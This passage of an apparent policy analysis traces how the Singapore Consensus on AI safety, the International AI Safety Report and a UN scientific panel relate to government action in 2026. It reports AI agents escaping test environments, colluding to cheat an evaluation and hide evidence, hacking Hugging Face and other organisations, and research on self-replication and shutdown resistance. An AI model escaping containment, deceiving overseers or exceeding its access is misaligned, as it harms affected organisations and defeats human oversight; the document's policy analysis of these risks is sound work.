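The evidence that organisations agree on these principles is weaker than the number of citations suggests. Much of it comes from companies' own descriptions of their products, which show only what the companies say they do. Several of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, also had employees among the contributors. The contributors partly acknowledge these limits, calling their findings "exploratory" and saying there is less agreement here than in more established areas of AI risk.

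The document also cites the host's own policies as evidence. Its passages on government rules and guidance cite Chinese documents under all ten principles and Singaporean ones under seven. Including the Chinese documents makes sense because they show that Beijing wants many of the same controls as Western governments, which is the strongest argument for treating agent safety as an area of mutual interest. But Singapore helped choose the subject, supplied most of the secretariat and then appeared in the text as one of the governments that independently support the principles. This probably didn't distort the principles much, since most are ordinary computer security, but it did put Singapore's guidance in a document signed by scientists from a dozen other countries.

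The companion report also leaves out the danger that worried the Beijing scientists most. Its controls are for agents that are malfunctioning, hijacked or misused. It states that it doesn't address agents that work exactly as their engineers intended but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Interruptibility would still help with such agents, but an operator would first have to notice that something was wrong.

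### Red lines in the second edition

The second edition drops the first's single mention of "red lines" and uses the phrase in four other places.

The most interesting change is in the introduction to the chapter on risk assessment. Song and colleagues had described risk thresholds as "useful markers for further intervention". In 2026 they serve as "early warnings or red lines", so a threshold can now be a limit as well as a prompt to look more closely. The Venice signatories had made much the same distinction in 2024.

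In the note for officials, the section on loss of control lists "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" as a research priority (it refers to section 1.4). An update at the start of the control chapter also calls for research to design red lines (sections 1.4 and 3.2). Another, at the start of the resilience chapter, calls for red lines for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development beyond what society can manage (section 2).

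None of these sections contains a red line. Section 1.4 describes how researchers could track early signs of loss of control, such as whether models can copy themselves or resist shutdown, but it doesn't discuss at what point anyone should stop. It cites a 2024 paper by Xudong Pan, who is also a contributor, and colleagues, titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The contributors are more cautious than that title. They consider such experiments evidence of particular abilities and say that current systems still can't cause a full loss of control.

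The note lists research that scientists should do, though, so it doesn't promise finished red lines. Some of the mismatch also seems due to haste. Section 2, on building safe systems, has nothing on AI speeding up its own development, and another passage refers to a section 1.6 that no longer exists. The phrase may have gone into the summaries late and never reached the detailed sections. The contributors may also have agreed that red lines were needed but not on what they should be. Either way, the phrase appears only in the parts that busy officials are most likely to read, which could make the work seem further along than it is.

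The 2026 text repeats word for word the first edition's sentence that if a system can substantially help with cyberattacks, this "may be considered an unacceptable risk". It also reports that attackers had used a model for largely automated attacks and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had much stronger hacking abilities. It predicts that models with similar abilities will spread and cause disruption within months. The condition in the repeated sentence had apparently been met, but the text neither says so nor discusses what should follow.

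A month earlier, the four founders of IDAIS, all of them also on the Singapore steering committee, had taken part in the London dialogue on the same danger, which called for binding law. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison between the two kinds of meeting, because some of the same people addressed the same threat within a few weeks. London didn't produce red lines either, but it did produce demands that governments and developers could refuse. The comparison is imperfect because the Singapore group was much larger and had a research agenda to update. Still, the difference is unlikely to be because the scientists had no views on what governments should do.

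### Asking for policy without proposing any

Bengio and colleagues call their text "not a policy document", as the first edition did. But they write that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, and that technical solutions "alone will be far from sufficient". They ask policymakers to establish ways for frontier developers to report more about their systems. The 2025 text also called technical solutions insufficient, but the new one is much more direct about what is lacking.

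These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a hundred people can agree that accountability is too weak without agreeing on a law. But the contributors' own account weakens the case for a text limited to research. They say that science may not even be the main bottleneck, and that researchers had known for years how to mitigate the problems behind some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies do it. More research wouldn't prevent incidents like those. Requiring companies to use existing methods might, but the contributors don't propose that.

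The second edition therefore moved a long way towards industry practice and only a little towards prohibitions, as one would expect from a process that needs broad agreement. Alibaba and Anthropic can both accept a principle based on things they already do, because it requires little change, while a prohibition worth having would stop at least one of them from doing something it wants to do. Tegmark's hope that rules would follow agreement could still come true, since safety rules often begin as written good practice, and regulators could turn least privilege or interruptibility into law fairly easily.

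The EU's AI Act, which the companion report cites, already included a rule that people must be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a stop button or something similar. The principle of interruptibility is only a recommendation, but it applies to more systems and also covers people's ability to undo what an agent has done.

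## What governments did after the Singapore meetings

Singapore presented the first Consensus to other governments at the ministerial roundtable of 28 May 2025, within three weeks of publishing it. According to Teo, the participants acknowledged it as an important document. IMDA officials also recommended it to the OECD's network of AI experts, to which they belong. In *Strengthening global AI Safety* they called it "not merely a list of ideas", but that would be true only if a government spent money or made a rule because of it.

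Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, said that Singapore's government had committed money under its National AI R&D Plan and that responsible AI was among the areas of fundamental research it was interested in. She didn't say that the Consensus had influenced the spending, and Singapore, which already worked on AI testing, might have funded the same research anyway. Better evidence of influence would be a call for grant applications that cites the Consensus, or a grant for one of its more unusual proposals, such as planting hidden flaws in models to see whether auditors find them.

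### The India summit

Teo made these remarks in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during that year's international AI summit. Moderators raised the Consensus in at least two sessions that day. Lee Tiedrich, an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, mentioned it when she asked Teo how governments can turn science into usable tools. In the other session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the former American ambassador Eileen Donahoe named it alongside the OECD's AI principles, and Teo was the only other speaker to mention it. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, talked about his organisation's work, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, talked about building agencies able to enforce standards. People who organise AI safety events evidently knew the Consensus well, but the other officials had their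 own frameworks to promote.

Teo drew on her earlier work on expanding Singapore's airport to explain why people should not expect quick results. An Airbus A380 taking off disturbs the air so much that the next aircraft has to wait longer. Choosing a safe distance took research, tests and simulations, including simulations of tropical thunderstorms, and airlines would have trouble if every country chose a different distance. If AI rules need similar preparation, nine months was too short for a research agenda to lead to a rule.

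Teo also thought that the subject itself could put governments off. She said almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-made images, and she feared losing the attention of her ASEAN colleagues if the discussion became too theoretical. Singapore had passed a law the year before that requires online services to remove such material once someone notifies them of it. The law addresses an AI harm, but she didn't present it as a result of the Consensus.

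Cormann's contribution mattered more for what came later. He called coordinated transparency and incident reporting the most critical piece of safety infrastructure for the most advanced AI. According to Digital Watch, 25 organisations in nine countries had already reported on how they manage risks, under a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process. He wanted the next stage to cover failures and near misses, using a common reporting framework from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that Singapore then co-chaired with South Korea. This reporting system might eventually become an international centre that passes alerts between governments and AI companies, without penalties for companies that report in good faith.

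### The breaches of summer 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, hundreds of agents took part, left notes for each other and tried to cover their tracks when they went beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI had not intended the attack. The agents broke in to complete a task OpenAI had given them, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

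Anthropic later reported that its Claude models had breached three companies' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Meta and Google also said that their AI had hacked other organisations. In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (The Straits Times, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026).

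Scientists and companies issued public warnings more often over the same months. An assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts issued the Rome Declaration on 16 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned in the statement "Pacing the Frontier" that they could be close to automating AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Critics suspected the companies of trying to limit competition, or to cut spending before going public.

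Any of these events could have moved governments without help from Singapore.

### The leaders' call of 21 September

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, started the first joint response, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). This one-page statement on "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time, was published as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly. It mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems, as well as warnings from leading scientists and executives about the pace of development.

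It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
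- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The request for "mandatory" tests is less strict than it sounds, because companies would put the tests into their own protocols. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged binding safety measures, and they may well want them. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly reports that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no threshold.

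Testing before release would also have done little about the breach that prompted the statement, because OpenAI's agents escaped and did the damage during a test. The request for shared incident reports is more useful here, since those reports could have warned other developers to check their own test environments.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objected that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing European law and laws against hacking. He thought prison sentences for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' recklessness. His criticism would apply even more strongly to a research agenda, which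 takes even longer to affect companies.

### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the time of publication, according to the Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The published list matches that count and includes two people from Finland, one for the European Commission, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong.

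The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved in the call, but its own list of signatories includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which are all in Asia, and Turkey, which is partly there. No other country in East, South or Southeast Asia signed, although Singapore had promoted the Consensus hardest in that region. Japan, India, Malaysia and Indonesia were all absent at the launch.

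The Straits Times reported that eleven more countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed the call by 28 October, though The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* gives the number as nine. With either figure, more governments had signed the call than there were countries and organisations at Teo's roundtable, which had 18.

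### A treaty to explore

On 27 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, took the idea of an institution further in his speech to the General Assembly. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he wanted countries to explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims and a way of meeting, and leave most detailed duties to later agreements. Such a treaty is easier to join than one with many limits, but it can take many years to restrain anyone.

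Balakrishnan suggested that an institution might combine functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre had also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Verification is much more demanding than setting standards because inspectors would need access to companies' models, and Balakrishnan named a lack of trust between countries as the basic obstacle.

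As an interim step, he proposed scientific cooperation, which governments could pursue while disagreeing about regulation. They would work towards a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, comparable tests, and a fast way to report serious incidents across borders. This is close to the reasoning behind the Singapore meetings. However, in CNA's account, the existing efforts he named as foundations were all from the UN, including its new scientific panel on AI, and not the Consensus.

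Parts of the speech went beyond the two Singapore texts. He wanted limits on what autonomous systems may do, which is a matter of rules rather than research. He did not want a pause, because he thought it was "too late to call for a halt" given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He later told reporters that it was too early to say whether a convention was necessary, and that he was pleased countries were assessing each other's "bottom lines, red lines, concerns and ambitions". By red lines he meant points on which a government will not give way in negotiations, not prohibitions on AI systems.

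### The incident-reporting pilot

Wong made Singapore's most concrete proposal on 28 October, when he suggested that interested countries start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting that Støre and Stubb hosted to follow up their call. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, participants would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and use that experience to decide whether to build a broader system. Participation would be voluntary, and small groups of countries from different regions would lead the work. Wong preferred this to setting up an "elaborate new international architecture" from the start.

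The most original part of the proposal is who would report. Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of advanced models comes from the companies that make them, although governments and businesses also see failures when they use the models. Suppose a hospital's AI agent tries to change patient records it has no reason to touch, and an access control blocks it. No patient is harmed, so the hospital may have no duty to tell anyone. If five hospitals in three countries had the same problem in a month, their combined reports would reveal a fault in the model that none of them could establish alone.

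Wong compared this to aviation, where authorities study near misses as well as accidents. The comparison has the same weakness as the first Consensus's comparison with Boeing and Airbus, because aviation reporting rests on legal duties and the pilot scheme would impose none. A company embarrassed by an incident could stay out. But users have less reason than developers to hide a model's faults, so a voluntary scheme may suit them better.

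Here, too, a leader finally cited the Singapore Consensus in support of a specific proposal. Prime Minister Wong wanted new safeguards to build on existing work, and named the Consensus along with the UN panel. Linking a negotiating position to the text is one form of follow-through. But Wong's own government had paid for the document, and press reports of his speech give no budget, start date or list of participating countries.

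Singapore's newspapers report that 22 countries and the European Commission took part in the meeting, whereas Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), a Romanian report citing the Norwegian government, says leaders from 31 countries did. The larger number may be a count of the countries that had endorsed the call, 20 originally and 11 later. According to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, the hosts' next step was to have experts from interested states study safer use of AI and possible international mechanisms. Wong's pilot could fit into that work, but the hosts had not adopted it.

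### The Paris Declaration

Twelve days later France gathered governments and companies for another online meeting. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed the resulting text on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Singapore is not among them. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, which made the attacker, and Hugging Face, which was the victim.

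The declaration is more cautious about incidents than Wong was. Its signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing information about serious ones and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". On other matters it is firmer than the September call. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), drawing on the French presidency's announcement, points out that the declaration has no timetable or sanctions.

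Singapore's absence is hard to interpret. The text was still open to new supporters, and it includes a role for the international network of AI testing institutes, to which Singapore belongs. Germany, Australia and Spain, which had all signed the September call, are also missing from the list. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Singapore objected to the content, and it may not have been in the meeting.

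The declaration's omission of the Consensus is a little more significant, because it does credit other earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. It names the Hiroshima process, companies' safety commitments at the Seoul summit, a G7 meeting in Evian, a UN Security Council meeting and the September call. All of these involved formal commitments or meetings of governments, so a scientists' research agenda may not have seemed to belong on the list.

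### Did the meetings cause any of this?

Shared staff, matching wording and citations of the Consensus are evidence that could separate the influence of the Singapore meetings from that of the breaches. Citations are the easiest to check.

| | Cites the Singapore Consensus? | Mentions the breaches? | What it asks governments to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, 21 September | No | Yes, without naming companies | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore an institution |
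| Balakrishnan's speech, 27 September | Not in CNA's account | Not in CNA's account | Explore a framework convention |
| Wong's proposal, 28 October | Yes, as work to build on | Speaks of serious incidents in general | Join a voluntary reporting pilot |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | No | No, but it covers cyber and AI control incidents | Share evaluation methods, results and warnings |

The evidence strongly suggests that the breaches, rather than the Singapore meetings, prompted the leaders' call. The call describes the breaches, and Støre told Norwegian media that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies. Nineteen other countries signed without having hosted a meeting in the Singapore series, so Singapore would probably have signed without hosting one too. Some of the scientists behind the Consensus may still have influenced the call, since it refers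 to warnings from leading scientists, but they had also been giving such warnings elsewhere.

The wording doesn't suggest Singapore's influence either. CNA notes that the request for evaluators to have sufficient access followed Amodei's suggestion that companies give independent evaluators access like that of employees. That suggestion is a more obvious possible source than the 2025 text, whose open questions included how much access each kind of test needs.

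Balakrishnan said that human beings "must ultimately remain in control and accountable", and the 2025 Consensus states that humans "should ultimately remain in control". This is the closest match in any of the speeches, and a speechwriter may have consulted the Consensus. However, the phrase is common, and the September call expresses the same idea in slightly different words.

A speech on 24 September 2026 by Tan Kiat How, a minister of state in Teo's ministry, may also reflect the Consensus. According to The Straits Times, he told a forum on China that countries should agree on when extra safeguards begin to apply, especially once tests show that a system has crossed an important capability threshold. IMDA's officials had left thresholds out of their essay on the Consensus, but their ministry was now recommending them in public. However, the leaders' call had mentioned thresholds three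 days earlier, so Tan could have taken the idea from there.

Shared staff link the scientific meetings more clearly to the pilot than to the leaders' call. Teo's ministry supports the meetings, its agency IMDA organises them, and Wong chairs the National AI Council that his government set up in February 2026, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*. The people advising him on AI almost certainly knew the Consensus well. The only visible link to the call is the Future of Life Institute, which had one person on the secretariat of the 2026 meeting. Three days after the call, Aguirre gave the institute's response to world leaders at the UN in *Statement* (2026). He welcomed calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but wanted "practical solutions". His response gives no sign that the institute was involved in the leaders' call.

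Some of the pilot's ideas predate the breaches. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, Teo warned the second Singapore meeting that after a failure or "a major security incident", policymakers might have little idea of how the systems involved work. Wong's complaint that knowledge about safety comes mostly from developers is nearly the same point. Scientists at both the 2025 and 2026 meetings also wanted shared incident reporting.

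But the OECD is at least as likely a source for the pilot. Cormann had asked in February for a common framework and reports of "failures and near misses", and Wong asked for common categories and mentioned "serious failures or near misses". Singapore was co-chairing the partnership behind that framework. Teo's aviation stories also came from her earlier job, so the comparison with aviation may not have come from the scientists.

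Singapore's interest in international safeguards predates both the scientific meetings and the proposals of autumn 2026. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, said that countries needed to work together on frontier AI and its safeguards, according to EDB's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023). This interest could have led to both the meetings and the proposals, even if the meetings did not cause the proposals.

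Most likely, the breaches determined the timing and brought in prime ministers and presidents, while the meetings and the OECD's work gave Singapore something ready to propose. Before July, Singapore's digital minister had talked about research priorities and testing tools. Within three months of the Hugging Face disclosure, Singapore's prime minister had signed a call for an international institution and its foreign minister had raised the idea of a treaty. The scientists had recommended neither in their two texts.

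Documents from before July could change this judgment. The meetings would deserve more credit if Singapore's officials had drafted a reporting pilot in May or June and cited the Consensus, and less if the first draft appeared in August and quoted only the OECD's framework. Norway and Finland have laws that give the public access to government documents, with exceptions for diplomacy, so drafts of the leaders' call may eventually be released. Singapore has no such general law.

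### Without Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the leaders' call, and neither had joined by the time Wong proposed his pilot. Two days before the call, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post. On 20 September, shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping, American and Chinese officials discussed a bilateral channel for AI concerns. The two countries were therefore willing to discuss AI risk with each other, but not in a group that Norway, Finland or Singapore had helped convene.

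Singapore bears little of the blame for the absence of the American and Chinese governments, since it only joined a call that others had drafted. Their absence still shows a limit to what the scientific meetings had achieved. American companies and Chinese institutions, including the state-affiliated CAICT in 2026, had sent people to the meetings, but these contacts had not brought either government into a joint statement that Singapore supported. Letting a researcher attend in a personal capacity requires very little of a government, whereas its president's signature would commit it to something.

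Singapore usually responds to its small size by working with other small countries. Teo told a UN session in New Delhi that Singapore, which has about 6 million people, started the Forum of Small States at the UN more than 30 years ago and that the Forum has about 108 members. By late October, more than 70 of those members had not endorsed the call. Balakrishnan acknowledged that Singapore could not impose a stable world of rules on others. He wanted flexible coalitions that start with willing countries and let the rest join when they are ready.

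That approach can work for a reporting pilot up to a point. Singaporean banks and hospitals could report what they see without permission from Washington or Beijing. But users saw the July attack only from the outside. OpenAI knew what its agents had been told to do and had the records of what they wrote to each other. Most likely, only an American law could make it hand that information over to a foreign government's scheme.

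## Assessments commissioned by governments: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Balakrishnan and Wong both named the UN's scientific panel on AI as existing work on which to build international safeguards. Many governments formally commissioned the panel's texts, as they did the International AI Safety Report, on which the first Singapore Consensus drew heavily. The Singapore meetings never had such a commission. If government involvement gives a scientists' text more official weight, the effect should be easiest to see in these two cases.

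### A commission from Bletchley Park

The British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended on 2 November 2023 with an agreement to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI. Rishi Sunak said in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the idea was inspired by how governments had set up the IPCC, the climate panel, and that every country had committed to nominating experts.

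Sunak's government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and supplied the secretariat. The summit chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the scientists to summarising existing research and identifying research priorities, and excluded "policy or regulatory recommendations". The governments at Bletchley had therefore asked for much the same kind of text that Singapore published eighteen months later, and had ruled out proposals for prohibitions in advance.

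The UK government then published detailed rules on 1 February 2024, in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each country at the summit nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. The chair tries to bring the advisers to agreement and decides alone if that fails. He also has the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

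If the French and Chinese advisers both objected to a sentence about models with public weights, they could argue against it and, if they lost, have their disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix, but they couldn't remove it. Governments have much more control over the climate panel's summaries, which they approve line by line.

Because governments have no veto, they also don't have to take responsibility for the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. In his foreword, Bengio thanks the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

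### Thirty countries, then twenty-nine

The Singapore texts report that 33 governments backed the Safety Report in 2025 and 29 in 2026. Only one government left, and the rest of the drop comes from the two texts counting differently.

The first edition, published in January 2025, lists advisers from 30 countries and three organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN), for a total of 33 nominating bodies. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026 and lists advisers from 29 countries and the same three organisations. The summary by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives the same count. Singapore apparently counted the organisations the first time but not the second.

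The United States is the only name missing from the second list. The list of advisers in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated on 4 July 2025, still includes Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce, so the United States had taken part for some time after President Trump returned to office. Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version.

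The American government hasn't given a public reason. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international bodies, as it did from the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second seems more likely, because the United States also voted against the UN panel's members that February, before the panel had written anything.

### Reporting a danger without forbidding it

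The 2024 rules require reports to be "neutral on policy issues" and rule out policy recommendations. The two full editions use slightly looser wording. The first "does not recommend specific policies", and the second "does not make specific policy recommendations". The word "specific" leaves room for general advice, such as the second edition's statement that risks "must be effectively managed". That statement is uncontroversial and does not identify what governments should ban.

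The second edition's treatment of biological weapons shows how the rule works. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report what the companies did and leave readers to conclude that the same finding could be grounds for stopping a release. A developer with that finding would probably have failed to meet the Beijing red line on weapons, because the scientists there put the burden of proof on developers.

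The International AI Safety Report also makes no recommendation about testing. It finds that models more commonly tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A regulator could infer that nobody should release a model based on test results alone, but the report states only that most risk management remains voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law.

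In a foreword to the second edition, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went a little further than the scientists could. He described thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which developers promise to take a given step if a model reaches a given level of ability, as practical approaches that the report highlights. Ministers can thus use a neutral text to support a risk threshold, but they could also use it to support waiting, since the writers warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

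The rule did not reflect the chair's own views. Less than six weeks after the British government published it, Bengio signed the five red lines in Beijing. The other three founders of the independent dialogues, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, became senior advisers to the Safety Report. The report is better evidence than the Singapore meetings that the form of a scientists' text depends on who commissions it, because the governments put the restriction in writing before the work began.

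According to the UK government (2025), Bengio and the advisers agreed to the rules, and they may have done so willingly. Scientists who want ministers in thirty countries to read an assessment have good reason to keep their own demands out of it, particularly if they can publish those demands elsewhere.

### Forty people chosen through the General Assembly

The UN panel has a much broader mandate. The General Assembly decided to create it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Assembly set out how the panel would work in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

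The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call, considers nominations from governments and others, and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

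The UN panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs. It may not assess military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. It updates the General Assembly up to twice a year.

There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Both had publicly supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but the panel could not repeat the Call's request.

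At least four other members had worked on the Safety Report as writers or advisers. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, had also represented the UN on the Safety Report's advisory panel. To avoid duplication, the Safety Report narrowed its second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

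The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report in July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed the members, who called the report preliminary. Its topics range from breast cancer screening to the loss of minority languages, and some of its plainest statements are about control of AI. The members write that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence is accumulating that agents already do so. They also write that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes.

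These sentences are very different in tone from a research agenda, but they contain no "should". The panel gives a reason to bar anyone from giving such agents access to, say, a power grid until the guarantees exist, without proposing such a rule.

The members are more direct about money. They write that closing the gaps in evidence and expertise "requires sustained investment in Member State capacity", which is effectively a recommendation. Governments had asked for something similar. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in its work, and Iran's spoke up for developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The members may well have reached the same view independently, since most countries lack the expertise to assess advanced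 models. But the "non-prescriptive" requirement is evidently easier to relax for advice that most of the Assembly wants.

The report was written for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly created this yearly meeting at the same time as the panel, which has to present its findings there. According to a United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres and the co-chairs presented the report to journalists only the week before, so delegations had little time to study it unless they had seen drafts.

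Under the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs summarize the discussion, and governments don't negotiate a text. This protects the science from bargaining, but it also meant no delegation in Geneva had to accept or reject any of the panel's findings.

Guterres's role carried no such restriction, and at the launch he drew the conclusion that the panel had left open. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said, according to UN News (2026).

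### The September brief on loss of control

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived for the General Assembly and on the same day as the Norwegian and Finnish call. The brief covered the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and on wider research.

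The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of failure. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misreads the request, and making it more competent usually helps. It may also pursue a goal that conflicts with what its users want, which researchers call misalignment. Greater competence makes this second kind of failure worse, because a system that plans better gets closer to the wrong goal. According to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel considers the breach an example of misalignment. The agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal no developer had given them, and broke out of their test environment as a step towards it.

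The Singapore meeting's companion report on agents had set this danger aside two months earlier. This also means that developers could not rely on the next, more capable model to fix the problem.

The panel defines loss of control as having no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The usual definition is narrower and requires that people have no clear way to regain control. The breach wouldn't meet the usual definition because OpenAI did stop its agents, but one could argue that it met the panel's, since the company had failed to constrain them for weeks. The panel doesn't make that claim. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that presents the brief, describes the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, and says that the brief does not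 estimate how likely a severe case is or when it might happen.

The strongest language is in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). According to the release, current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do, and "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also raises the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of "collective security", which at the UN usually means states acting together against threats to peace.

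### Blunt about facts, careful about remedies

The brief is good evidence that scientists with a government mandate can be blunt. Neither Singapore text contains anything as alarming as the brief's sentence about safeguards, even though the Singapore contributors had no formal instruction to avoid prescriptions.

But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The companies had already disclosed the main facts, so the panel did not have to accuse anyone of hiding them. A private company's software was at fault, so no government had to defend itself. A brief on governments' use of AI for surveillance would be a harder test. The panel's mandate allows one, since it excludes only the military domain, and the July report already warns that concentrated AI capabilities could help authoritarian rule.

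The panel was much more cautious about remedies. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as "possible options for decision-makers" and issued no recommendations. It most prominently mentioned incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which most governments would find acceptable. It found that present training methods can produce agents that deceive their makers, so a reader could reasonably ask why it did not say whether companies should stop or limit their use of those methods until someone finds better ones.

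The boundary is also less clear than the official description suggests. The brief states that several layers of safeguards "need to be combined", which is advice, though hardly controversial. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Journalists dropped the distinction altogether. The headlines of dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* and Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* both attribute to the panel the kind of call it is not supposed to make.

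So a finding this alarming can have much the same public effect as a recommendation. But because the panel made no specific demand, others can't hold it against a government for refusing one, as they could if it refused the London dialogue's demand for a legal compact.

### The four signs

| Sign | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
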